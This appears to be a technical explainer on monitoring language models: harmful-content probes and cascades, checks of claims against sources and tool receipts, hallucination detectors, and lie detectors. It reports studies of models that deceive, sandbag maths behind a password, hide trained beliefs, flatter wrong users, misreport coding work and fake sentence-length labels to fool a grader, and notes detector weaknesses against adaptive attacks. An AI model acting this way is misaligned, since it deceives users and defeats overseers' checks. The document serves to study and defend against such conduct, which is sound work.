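The linear probe missed nearly every long attack because the harmful part was a tiny share of the text. An *attention probe* learns which tokens deserve more weight in the average, and it has several "heads", each with its own weights. It still missed 88% of long attacks. The *MultiMax probe* takes only the highest-scoring token for each head and adds the results:

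score = Σₕ maxⱼ ( *v*ₕ · *y*ⱼ )

Here *y*ⱼ stands for the activations at token *j* after a small neural network has transformed them, and *v*ₕ for the weights of head *h*. Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute the highest score. But a prompt of 900,000 tokens gives the probe 900,000 chances to score a harmless token highly, which helps explain why it blocked 7.8% of long ordinary prompts.

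As a compromise, the selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. A simplified example, with invented scores and unweighted averages, shows how the three approaches differ. In this example, the harmful tokens are adjacent, and a final score above 0 counts as a violation.

| Combining rule | Short attack: 20 tokens at 3, 20 at −1 | Long attack: 20 tokens at 3, 9,980 at −1 | Long acceptable prompt: 1 token at 3, 9,999 at −1 |
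|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 1.0 (flags) | −0.99 (misses) | −1.0 (allows) |
| Highest token | 3.0 (flags) | 3.0 (flags) | 3.0 (false block) |
| Highest average of ten in a row | 3.0 (flags) | 3.0 (flags) | −0.6 (allows) |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. A team that can't afford this can change the combining rule instead. The result of an automated search also supports this change. A language model repeatedly rewrote the code of an attention probe, producing about 2,500 designs, and both of the designs the researchers kept take the highest-scoring token. However, the search used some long prompts to compare designs, so it didn't purely test learning from short ones.

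The linear probe's overall score may be unfairly low. On 12 public datasets with another model, the researchers' linear probe did much worse than an ordinary linear classifier from earlier work, which they attribute to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. The attention probe also had the problem with long prompts, so that finding doesn't depend on the linear baseline. On the public datasets, where test items resembled the training items, the attention probe was among the best designs, with a typical AUROC about 0.03 higher than the ordinary linear classifier's. A team whose inputs are always short may therefore need nothing more elaborate than an attention probe.

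### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Google DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds. A prompt that the probe scores below the lower threshold passes, and one that scores above the higher threshold counts as a violation without further checking. Prompts in between go to a prompted language model. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, the probe never blocks anything alone. Google DeepMind's version avoids running the language model on clear violations, but it blocks a harmless prompt whenever the probe mistakenly scores it above the higher threshold.

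The cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone when it sent about 8% of cases to Flash. Sending more cases to Flash past the best point raised the error, so some of the probe's confident verdicts were better than Flash's. Kramár and colleagues put the cascade's cost at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every case.

That saving is larger than expected, since sending 8% of prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all if the prompts were equally long. The prompts sent to Flash may have been shorter than average, but an appendix to the paper also gives the share as about 3%. The error bars are wide, and the researchers compared thresholds on the test data when they plotted the results. The experiment is good evidence that a probe and a language model can complement each other, but the size of the saving is less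 certain.

The selected probe also missed 26% of the conversations that turned harmful and 42% of the attacks in an automated adversarial test. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. Their findings nonetheless informed the probes that Google DeepMind has since put into Gemini products, where the probes supplement other safeguards and take little compute.

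### Who can use probes and cascades

A company that owns its model can use probes, and so can a team that runs an open model on its own machines. *Prompted to Discriminate* describes a simple improvement for such teams and tests it on open models including Llama and Gemma. After the user's message, the software adds a 29-token instruction to classify the message as "malicious" or "benign", and the probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction. The model can reuse its computation on the user's message, so it only needs to process the added tokens. Adding the instruction consistently improved detection on benchmarks that were not used to train the probe.

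The team still has to choose a threshold, and a small sample of acceptable items can lead to a poor choice. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* set thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 10% or less, with 95% confidence. The probe stayed within that limit in two settings. On AgentDojo, a threshold based on 100 acceptable items produced false alarms on 18.7% of the test items. In a fourth setting, with only 23 acceptable items, the method returned no threshold.

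Manohararajah and Thangarasa point out that customers who use a model through a closed interface generally can't read its activations. The provider may run its own probes, but a customer such as a shop can't train one of them on its refund policy.

The shop can still build a cascade from checks that read text, with a small trained classifier first and a prompted judge second. Suppose it receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are violations. The invented classifier passes on 95% of violations and 5% of acceptable messages, and the judge then flags 90% of the violations and 1% of the acceptable messages it receives:

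| | Violations | Acceptable messages |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Passed to the judge | 950 | 49,950 |
| Blocked | 855 | About 500 |

The judge checks 50,900 messages instead of a million. At 0.136 cents per call, the price of the Qwen judges in the earlier cost comparison, that costs about $69 instead of $1,360, plus the small cost of the classifier. The shop blocks only 0.05% of acceptable messages but misses 145 of the 1,000 violations. The classifier never sent 50 of these to the judge, so a better judge could not catch them.

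The shop should choose the classifier's threshold mainly by how many violations the classifier sends to the judge, then check whether it can afford the resulting number of judge calls. It should also test the judge on messages the classifier has sent it, because these are harder than ordinary traffic. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of all acceptable messages might wrongly flag a much larger share of the acceptable ones in this group.

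## Checking an answer against sources and records

An honesty module can check a statement such as "I paid the roofer $480" against a ledger, a document or a log, regardless of whether the model represents it as true. Classifiers and probes for harmful content can't determine whether such a statement is true.

### Citations, quotations and actions

Code can check whether a cited article exists. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), written for teachers who mark computing dissertations, describes a method that first looks up the article's DOI (a permanent identifier) or web address and searches catalogues for its title. According to the paper, this step alone catches most wholly invented references. If the article exists, the next step compares the cited authors, year, journal and page numbers with the catalogue's record, which can expose a real title attached to the wrong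 authors.

This rule is less exact than a spending cap, because a real reference may contain a typing error or a translated title. The tool in *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) measures how closely the spelling matches and returns a confidence score, so someone has to choose a threshold. *CiteAudit* (2026) reports that existing tools still handle messy formatting badly. Some real works, such as unpublished manuscripts, appear in no catalogue. *RefVerifier* (2026) therefore separates references it can't validate from suspicious ones, where the title and authors don't match.

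Other statements need different records:

| Statement | Exact test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "The report says, 'Sales fell by 4%.'" | Search the report for the quoted words | Whether the quotation supports the answer's conclusion |
| "I saved the summary as june.pdf." | Find the file and compare its creation time with the start of the run | Whether the summary is any good |
| "I ran the tests and they passed." | Find a test run in the log after the last edit, with an exit code that means success | Whether the tests cover the new code |
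| "I found three flights under $300." | Count the matching results in the tool's stored output | Whether the search covered every airline |

The requirement that tests run after the last edit is easy to forget. Without it, an agent could run the tests, break the code with another edit and still pass the check.

These tests depend on accurate records, so the model shouldn't write the records itself. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools creates a signed receipt for each call. The receipt covers the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and a *hash* of the input and of the output. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text does. Code also extracts facts such as prices and dates from the output. If the model reports five results and the receipt records three, code can detect the mismatch. It can also detect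 when a claim cites a receipt that doesn't exist.

*Actions with Receipts* (2026) checks a quotation's words, its position in the source, a hash and the document's version. An auditor can then confirm the quotation months later, even if someone has since edited the document.

### A code change and its description

The tool *hearsay* uses 31 text patterns to find claims in a coding agent's description of its work, then runs a separate check for each kind of claim. In the developers' demonstration, an agent has renamed a function from "greet" to "hello" and made six claims about the change:

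| Claim | What the code finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed the function and updated every place that uses it | Two places still use the old name | Demonstrably not done |
| Added tests for "hello" | One test, which contains no condition and so can't fail | Contradicted |
| No breaking changes | The two leftover uses will break | Demonstrably not done |
| Documentation updated | No documentation file changed | Demonstrably not done |
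| Improved performance | No measurement | Unverifiable |
| Fixes issue 42 | The tool works offline and can't read the issue | Unverifiable |

To check the performance claim, someone would have to time the old and new versions on the same work. The claim about issue 42 would need judgement even if the tool could read the issue, since a change may fix the symptom a user reported without fixing its cause. Because *hearsay* normally reads code without running it, it can't verify "All tests pass" either, but a log of the test run would settle that claim. A developer who gets many "unverifiable" verdicts should therefore look for missing records before turning to a model.

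A favourable verdict is weaker evidence than an unfavourable one. The tool tests "documentation updated" by looking for a change to any documentation file, so an agent could pass by correcting a comma. The check for breaking changes looks for functions that the agent removed or renamed. It doesn't yet detect a swap in the order of a function's two inputs, which can break just as much code, though the developers list this as future work.

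They also argue that the patterns can safely miss a claim, because the tool never marks a claim false without proof. That protects honest authors, but a false claim in unfamiliar wording gets through without a verdict. Listing the sentences that matched no pattern would at least show reviewers which ones have not been checked.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, used looser rules to check the descriptions of 23,247 code changes by five coding agents. Their score combines three signs: whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentions changed, and whether its wording suits the task. It flagged 1.7% of the descriptions. On 600 changes that people had labelled, 74% of its flags were right, and it caught 55% of the clearly misleading descriptions. The researchers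 drew these 600 from different score ranges, so the results don't show what share of all 23,247 descriptions is misleading.

They also measured similarity with an embedding model, which flagged 60% of all the changes. Only 8% of its flags on the labelled set were correct.

### From similarity to entailment

An answer's similarity to its source is a poor test of whether the source supports it, because a false answer can closely resemble the source. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports that an embedding-based detector had a false-positive rate of 0% on one set of questions and 100% on HaluEval, a benchmark of invented answers, where it flagged every sound answer. The paper attributes this to newer models writing plausible errors that stay close to the source's meaning.

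An *entailment model* is trained to compare a claim with a passage. It returns "entailment" if the passage supports the claim, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" if the passage does neither.

A long answer may mix true and false claims, so the application first splits it into separate claims. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), a software library for checking answers, uses a language model to do this and requires each claim to make sense alone. For example, "He wants a quarter of it first" might become "The roofer wants a quarter of the $4,810 total before he starts work." If the splitting model misidentifies "he", the entailment model will check a claim that was not in the answer. Logs should therefore keep both the original sentence and the rewritten claim.

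Goswami and Kurra (2025), in *HALT-RAG*, combine two ready-made language models with simple features such as word overlap and length. The system compares source and answer in blocks of 320 tokens, and a small classifier turns the results into a verdict. They report F1 scores of 0.776 on summaries, 0.979 on answers to questions and 0.739 on dialogue, all from HaluEval. The published precision, recall and accuracy fit together only if half the items are unsupported, which makes it possible to work out both error rates:

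| Task | Unsupported items missed | Supported items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 15% | 34% |
| Answers to questions | 3% | 2% |
| Dialogue | 22% | 32% |

The detector wrongly flags about a third of sound summaries. Setting aside the least certain tenth of items raised the share of correct flags among the remaining summaries from 71% to 80%. A team could send the uncertain tenth to a person or a stronger judge. Goswami and Kurra used clean, relevant sources and warn that they haven't tested the system on the irrelevant passages that real searches return. The detector also can't detect a conflict that depends on two blocks at once.

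### A sum of money, checked two ways

Suppose the assistant has retrieved a quote that reads, "The total is $4,810. A deposit of $1,200 is due before work starts." A rule extracts every dollar figure from the answer and flags any that doesn't appear in the quote. An entailment model compares the whole sentence with the quote. The model's verdicts below are invented, but plausible:

| Answer | Correct? | Number rule | Entailment model |
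|---|---|---|---|
| "The job will cost you just under four thousand." | No | Allows, as it finds no figure | Contradiction |
| "The total is $4,180." | No | Flags | Entailment |
| "You pay a deposit of $4,810." | No | Allows, as the figure is in the quote | Contradiction |
| "After the deposit, you'll owe $3,610." | Yes | Flags | Neutral |

The first answer contradicts the quote in different words, so exact matching can't detect the contradiction. The second answer swaps two digits but otherwise matches. The model classifies the sentence as supported, but the rule detects the difference.

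There is evidence that models make the second kind of error. *NumPert* (2025) altered numbers so that true claims became false, and found that every leading model it tested was highly vulnerable. In its opening example, the model still labels the altered claim true. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on altered examples greatly reduces this weakness. Both papers study fact-checking with language models, so their results may not apply to a small entailment model inside a product. A team can test its own model by changing one digit in each of 100 supported sentences and counting how many still pass.

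Flagging every answer that fails either check would catch all three errors in the table, but it would also block the correct subtraction. To avoid that, the application could calculate the balance itself and add it to the record. It could also store the total and the deposit as separate fields, as tool receipts do, so that code can compare the deposit in the answer with the deposit in the quote. Developers would still have to build the step that identifies which field a sentence refers to.

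### HaluGate's three stages

vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, announced HaluGate in December 2025. It compares an answer with the results of the tools that the model called, using three small trained models in turn:

1. A question classifier labels the user's message as needing a factual check or not. "When was Einstein born?" needs one, and a request for a poem doesn't.
2. A token detector takes the tool results, the question and the answer, and scores each token of the answer. It joins neighbouring tokens that score above 0.8 into one unsupported span.
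3. An entailment model compares each span with the tool results. A contradiction counts as a serious error and "neutral" as a lesser one. If the results support the span, HaluGate drops the flag.

In the announcement's example, a tool reports that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 metres tall, and the model answers "1950" and "500 meters". HaluGate marks both as contradictions. The application can then block the answer, add a warning, pass the result on to other software or only log it.

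These are the developers' own measurements:

| Component | Accuracy | Median delay | Delay at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question classifier | 96.4% correct on validation data | 12 ms | 28 ms |
| Token detector | F1 of 0.59 on unsupported content | 45 ms | 89 ms |
| Entailment model | Not given | 18 ms per span | 42 ms per span |
| Whole pipeline | Not given | 76 ms | 162 ms |

vLLM says that the detector alone misses nearly half of the unsupported content and that a third of its flags are wrong. As in any cascade, the later model can't catch what the earlier one missed, so the full pipeline must also miss nearly half, or more if the entailment model clears some correct flags. This matters for the changed digit too. If a team sends the number rule's flags through the entailment model, the model may clear them.

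The delay grows with the number of flagged spans and the length of the tool results. The totals are sums of the component times for one flagged span, and with five spans the median would be about 148 ms. According to the announcement, detection takes about 125 ms with 4,000 tokens of tool results and 365 ms with 16,000, well above the figures in the table.

The question classifier is there to save computation. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), the project's paper, gives the average cost as

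cost = *C*₁ + *p* × ( *C*₂ + *k* × *C*₃ )

where *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃ are the costs of the three components in order, *p* is the share of questions that need checking and *k* is the average number of flagged spans. The announcement says that about 35% of questions need no check and claims an "efficiency gain" of 72.2%. But if all questions cost about the same to check, skipping 35% of them can't save more than 35%. With the median delays and one span per answer, the average falls from 63 ms to 12 + 0.65 × 63 ≈ 53 ms, a saving of 16%. The paper expects to skip 40–60% of questions, which would save more.

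This classifier could also skip agent claims that need checking. "Pay this morning's invoice" isn't a factual question, so the classifier may mark it as needing no check, and then nothing compares the agent's claim "I paid the roofer" with the bank's reply. A team that monitors an agent should run the comparison whenever the model has called a tool. When there is no tool result to check the answer to a factual question against, HaluGate labels the answer as unverified.

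These detectors lose accuracy on new material. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.840 on familiar data and 0.808 on answers from language models left out of training. Training on one dataset and testing on another lowered it further, to 0.744 in one direction and 0.634 in the other. The probes in *Grounding Probes* (2026) read the activations of a separate "observer" model, so they can check text from a model whose internals are closed. After training on the RAGTruth dataset, they reached an AUROC of 0.837–0.943 on HaluEval's answers to questions but only 0.643–0.704 on its summaries, although RAGTruth contains summaries too.

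### Probes that flag invented names and facts

Even without a document to check an answer against, a probe may detect that a model is inventing something. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is writing.

To get labels, the researchers had models write long, detailed answers on subjects such as biography and law. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then marked each named item as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as inventions, so they also trained the probe to flag true details that the search couldn't confirm.

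The labels are fairly noisy. A person who checked 50 items agreed with Claude on 84% of them (95% interval 71–92%). The researchers also planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia. Claude found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. A LoRA probe is trained together with small parts added to the model. The comparison methods estimate the model's uncertainty, for instance by checking whether its repeated answers agree in meaning.

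| Test set | Best uncertainty method, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, AUROC | Caught by LoRA probe at 10% false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers, not in training | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics, not in training | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes clearly beat the uncertainty methods on long answers, but an AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. Suppose an answer names 40 things, ten of them invented. The LoRA probe would catch about seven and wrongly flag three of the 30 real ones. In another test, the researchers stopped the model and had it decline to answer whenever the probe's score rose too high. Reducing false answers meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct ones. They conclude that the probes aren't yet reliable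 enough for production.

LoRA probes transferred well between models. When a probe built on one model scored another model's answers, its AUROC was typically within 0.02–0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers. A team that rents its main model could therefore run the answers through an open model with a probe, though it would have to pay for the extra pass. Probes trained on short answers transferred less well to long ones, with an AUROC about 0.10 below that of probes trained on long answers. Teams will be tempted to train only on short answers because they are much easier to label.

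Results conflict on whether classifiers work as well on new subjects. Performance did not drop on the medical answers, but Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found that classifiers reading individual neurons fell from an AUROC of 0.783 within a subject to 0.563 in a new one. They tested five models with three to eight billion parameters on six subjects, including judging the mood of financial news, making moral judgements and finding faults in code. They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, so much of the drop may come from changing the task. They also selected each classifier's neurons from more than 300,000 readings using only 1,000 questions per subject, which makes it easy to pick neurons that suit one dataset. The medical test is closer to what an assistant does, but it provides little evidence about short judgements.

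Training doesn't guarantee an advantage either. Yaldiz and colleagues used claims from biographies to compare methods that need no documents, and AUROC ranged from about 0.64 to 0.72. Asking the model how confident it was gave the highest AUROC for both models they tested, beating two trained methods that had done much better on trivia.

Probes for named items can also miss errors about how real things are related. If an answer credits a real court ruling to the wrong judge, both the ruling and the judge exist, so the probe has no invented name to flag.

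### Supported answers that still mislead

The answer "The roofer's total is $4,810" can match the quote exactly and still mislead a user who doesn't know that the quote expires tonight. An entailment model would miss this omission because it checks only the claims in the answer, and none of them mentions the deadline. Gong and colleagues classified 432 descriptions of code changes that people had found partly or wholly misleading, and 22% left out significant changes. The most common fault, at 45%, was claiming changes that the agent hadn't made.

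Code can list what an answer leaves out, such as changed files that a description doesn't mention or tool receipts that no claim refers to. The list will often be too long, because an agent may make 40 searches that the user doesn't need to hear about. The policy's owner can narrow it by naming the facts that an answer must include. For a price quote, these might be the total, the deposit and the expiry date.

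A wrong source is harder to detect, because an answer that repeats its error still matches it. If a fraudster has changed the bank account on the roofer's invoice, the assistant can report the new account number accurately. The quotation matches, the entailment model finds support, and a hash taken when the invoice arrived shows only that nobody has altered it since. Comparing the number with the account the user paid last year would reveal the change.

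Even the log of an agent's actions can be wrong. *Hearsay* (2026), a paper unrelated to the tool of that name, examined 395 records of coding agents' runs and found 33 that would mislead a reader, mostly because tool calls were missing. One agent program, SWE-agent, produced 31 of the 33. In a separate experiment, the researchers inserted software that reported a failed test as passed, both to the model and in the record. A model that repeats this result is passing on the output it received, and checking its statement against the same record would wrongly confirm it. The researchers found the true result using a separate log of what the test program had done in the operating system.

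## Training a detector for lies

A coding agent that passes on a false test result isn't lying if it has no reason to doubt the result. A lie detector has to distinguish that agent from one that read the real result and misreported it. To train the detector, a team needs examples of both, and each label has to reflect what the model believed as well as whether its statement was true.

### Finding out what a model believes

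Researchers usually look for a contradiction between a model's neutral answer and its answer under pressure. In one test by Hopkins and colleagues, a model chooses a move in a chess position. It then gets the same position with a warning that the developers will shut it down if its rating passes 1,200. If it picks a worse move and sticks to it when the user asks it to reconsider, the researchers treat the answer as a possible lie.

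But a contradiction can have other causes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such ambiguities make it significantly harder to show that any detector is reliable.

Role-play is one reason it can be hard to tell whether a model is lying. Suppose a prompt tells the model to act as a drug company's spokesman and stress a packaging defect instead of possible contamination. When a customer asks about a recall, the model blames the packaging. It may be lying, writing lines for a character, or sincerely repeating what the prompt led it to believe. Its answer to the neutral question would be the same in all three cases.

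A model can also appear to lie when it is only giving a trained response. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may learn only which words should follow the question. Hopkins and colleagues repeat a comparison between such a model and a stick insect, which gives other animals a false belief without planning to.

Wang and colleagues trained a version of Claude to do maths badly unless the prompt contained a password. To test whether it recognised its wrong solutions, they had it continue the conversation. It labelled 77% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but also 40% of its correct ones.

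Some contradictions are random variation. Suppose a model changes its answer to 10% of two-choice questions when asked again. If the user always argues for the other answer the second time, the model will appear to agree dishonestly on about 100 of 1,000 questions, even if the user's opinion has no effect. A researcher can measure this variation by asking each question twice without expressing an opinion.

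Hopkins and colleagues found many such false positives in their tests of *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user who is wrong). GPT-5 reviewed their labels and changed about a quarter of them overall, and 46% of those in tests where the prompt attributed the user's message to the model itself.

The reviewed labels are still doubtful. A researcher checked about ten examples of each kind and agreed with GPT-5 on every sycophancy case but only 60% of the cases from games. GPT-5's instructions also defined lies more broadly than the researchers did, to include omissions and technically true but misleading statements.

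### Detectors that learn one kind of lie

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. The models contradicted facts they had stated correctly elsewhere, hid their abilities, agreed with mistaken users and gave false reasons for their answers. To get false reasons from a model, the researchers first showed it examples in which a star marked the correct answer, then put the star beside a wrong answer. The model often chose the starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star.

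They then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer a question such as "Did you lie?" with one letter. Each training set had about 5,000 examples, half of them lies. They trained the models on half the kinds of lie and tested them on the rest.

| Detector | Lies in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 before fine-tuning | Kinds later used in training | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 after fine-tuning | Kinds used in training | 0.95 |
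| Gemma 3 after fine-tuning | Other kinds | 0.70–0.75 |
| Qwen3-235B with a prompt only | No training on any kind | 0.98–0.99 |

The fine-tuned detectors were barely better at detecting new kinds of lie than the same models given only a prompt. Most of the improvement on familiar lies came from the first 400 training examples, and combining more kinds of lie in training did not improve detection of new kinds.

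To see what these scores mean for a user, suppose that the scores of lies and honest statements follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres *d* widths (standard deviations) apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)  and  share of lies caught = Φ(*d* − *z*)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and *z* is 1.645 for 5% false alarms and 2.326 for 1%. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, so the table is only a guide.

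| AUROC | Lies caught at 5% false alarms | Lies caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10% | 2% |
| 0.72 | 21% | 7% |
| 0.82 | 36% | 15% |
| 0.88 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 72% |

A team that tested its detector only on the kinds of lies it was trained on would expect it to catch three-quarters of lies at a 5% false-alarm rate, but the detector might catch only one in five lies of a new kind.

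The Qwen result suggests trying a large prompted model before training anything. But Qwen was identifying its own lies, so its score and the Gemma scores may come from different statements. Some of the test prompts also told the model to lie, which makes the lie easy to spot by reading the prompt. The researchers also fine-tuned the large Qwen model, but its score was already so high that the results were inconclusive.

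Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor transfer:

- **The model may not know why it gave its answer.** One process may pick the starred option while another writes a justification from the content of the question. If the second process gets no information from the first, it invents a plausible reason and conceals nothing. Training a model to report such a "lie" would ask it for a fact it can't reach.
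- **Some of the lies may be reflexes.** A model with little confidence may change its answer because of how the user phrased the question. A detector trained on such cases may learn what agreement looks like.
- **The context may have changed the model's beliefs.** The labels would then be wrong, and the detector would learn to notice a change of context.

In each case, a detector could score well on familiar lies by learning the surface features of a setting. The transfer results fit this account. Training on a model's denials that it could handle pictures made of text characters helped detect lies in the chess test, where the model also hid an ability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Models also detected lies better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" That fits the explanation about self-knowledge, but a model playing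 a role may also be staying in character.

Poor self-knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because activation probes have the same difficulty without asking the model anything. *Liars' Bench*, a public dataset that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains lies and honest replies from several open models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* used it to train probes on one kind of lie, in which a prompt told the model to deceive the user about simple facts. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly elsewhere. With the most training data and full access to activations, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on this kind of lie and 0.67 on other kinds. Training on more than about 560 transcripts made the probes slightly worse at detecting the other kinds.

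The probe for Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance (0.49) when the model gave wrong answers to users who had announced a harmful aim. Bad labels may explain part of this. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, had another model check Llama's labels for this kind of lie. It disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones, and a separate check suggested that about a third of the underlying exam questions have faulty answer keys. If every disputed label were wrong, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only

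1 − (0.34 + 0.13)/2 ≈ 0.77

A useful detector should still do much better than 0.49, so label errors alone don't explain the failure.

### Models trained to hide a belief

Auditors worry most about a model that has learned to conceal something during training, with no instruction to lie in its prompt. Researchers imitate this by fine-tuning a model to behave in a certain way and deny it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Earlier tests may therefore have penalised detectors for not flagging statements that weren't lies.

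The researchers trained 13 models of their own, covering seven hidden behaviours, from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. One assumes that the user is female. It uses the feminine verb form when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English.

To make each model, the researchers wrote a prompt describing the behaviour, collected answers to about 2,000 generated questions, made small corrections to the answers and fine-tuned the model on them without the prompt. They counted a denial as a lie only if the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected unfamiliar tasks. The gender models based on the older Qwen version acted on the belief in 60% of cases, and those based on the newer version did so in 78%, though no model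 would need the belief in every case.

The study compared four detectors. The *Apollo probe* averages a score over the activations of the model's answer. The *Did-You-Lie probe*, new in this study, reads the activations at the model's yes or no to a follow-up question, "did you lie in the last message?" The *unrelated-questions classifier* uses the probabilities the model gives to yes and no on 50 questions about other subjects. The fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro prompted as a judge, reads the transcript and the model's reasoning but not the system prompt.

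The first test of the detectors used trivia questions, with prompts that told 31 open models to lie or gave them a reason to. The models had between two billion and a trillion parameters, and all four detectors did better on the more capable ones. This suggests that lies don't automatically become harder to detect as models improve.

The detectors did much worse on the models trained to hide a belief. *Balanced accuracy* in the table is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so random guessing scores 0.5. The figures are medians, except for the judge's score on prompted lies, which is the range for the two original Qwen models.

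| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Balanced accuracy: trained lies | AUROC: prompted lies | AUROC: trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Judge reading the reasoning | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 | – | – |

The Apollo probe scores a lie higher than an honest answer about three times in four, but its balanced accuracy is near chance because its threshold is in the wrong place. The researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary questions. A team could choose a better one using labelled lies from the model under audit, but to label them it would already have to know what the model was hiding.

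Fine-tuning explains only part of the drop. When the gender behaviour came from a prompt instead of training, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were still near chance, so they apparently can't recognise this kind of lie however it arises. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably did cause its drop.

The judge scored 0.82 partly because the researchers discarded lies whose reasoning didn't reveal the model's belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. The same judge scored only 0.53 on prompted lies from Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out separate reasoning. It could fail similarly on a model that kept its reasoning vague.

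Tests of this kind also can't include lies that no method can reveal, because researchers need some way to find out what the model believes before they can label a statement as a lie. This study covers only two closely related base models, and nobody trained them to escape the detectors. Detection could be harder in practice.

Cooney and colleagues also corrected a well-known earlier result. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe now called the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false alarm rate. Their released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, but the probe judges a whole answer by its average token score. With the threshold set correctly, detection on their role-play dataset fell to 73.2%.

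A detector can look better than it is if its false-alarm rate is measured per token but the product judges whole answers. Suppose 98 ordinary answers have 500 tokens each, all scoring −2, and two short answers have five tokens each, all scoring 1. A threshold just above −2 flags only ten of the 49,010 tokens, or about 0.02%, but it flags both short answers, which are 2% of the 100 answers. To keep false alarms to 1% of answers, the team would have to raise the threshold, and the detector would then catch fewer lies. A buyer should therefore ask whether a vendor calculated its false-alarm rate on the same units that the product will judge.

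### Training the model to be honest or to confess

Developers can also train the model to lie less, instead of detecting its lies from outside. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations in which the prompt encourages deception and the model answers honestly. In one example, a car-repair assistant has instructions to play down dangerous faults. When the user asks whether it has deceptive instructions, the assistant admits that it does.

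They tested the result in five settings unrelated to this data, including the maths test with a password and the model with a hidden goal. On average, the share of honest answers rose from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on ordinary text or code had a clearly smaller effect, so the improvement didn't come simply from disrupting the model's earlier training in dishonesty.

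Honesty training improved lie detection only modestly. When the researchers quoted a model's answer back to it and asked whether the answer contained falsehoods, the average AUROC was 0.82. Using the honesty-trained version with an honesty prompt raised the average to 0.88. The researchers also tried linear probes but dropped them after poor early results.

A higher honesty rate isn't always what a product needs. In one of the five settings, the user states a harmful aim, and the model counts as honest only if it still answers correctly. A team that made its model more honest in this way would need a separate check for harmful content.

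OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to admit mistakes in a separate report, which it writes after its answer when a system message requests one. In this "confession", the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainty. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the main answer.

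In one test, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, apparently to fool the grader. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI reports a false-negative probability of 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. This figure measures how often the model both broke an instruction and failed to confess, whereas a miss rate usually measures the share of violations that go undetected. If a model breaks instructions in 200 of 1,000 tasks and doesn't confess in 44 of those 200, the false-negative probability is 4.4%, but the miss rate is 22%.

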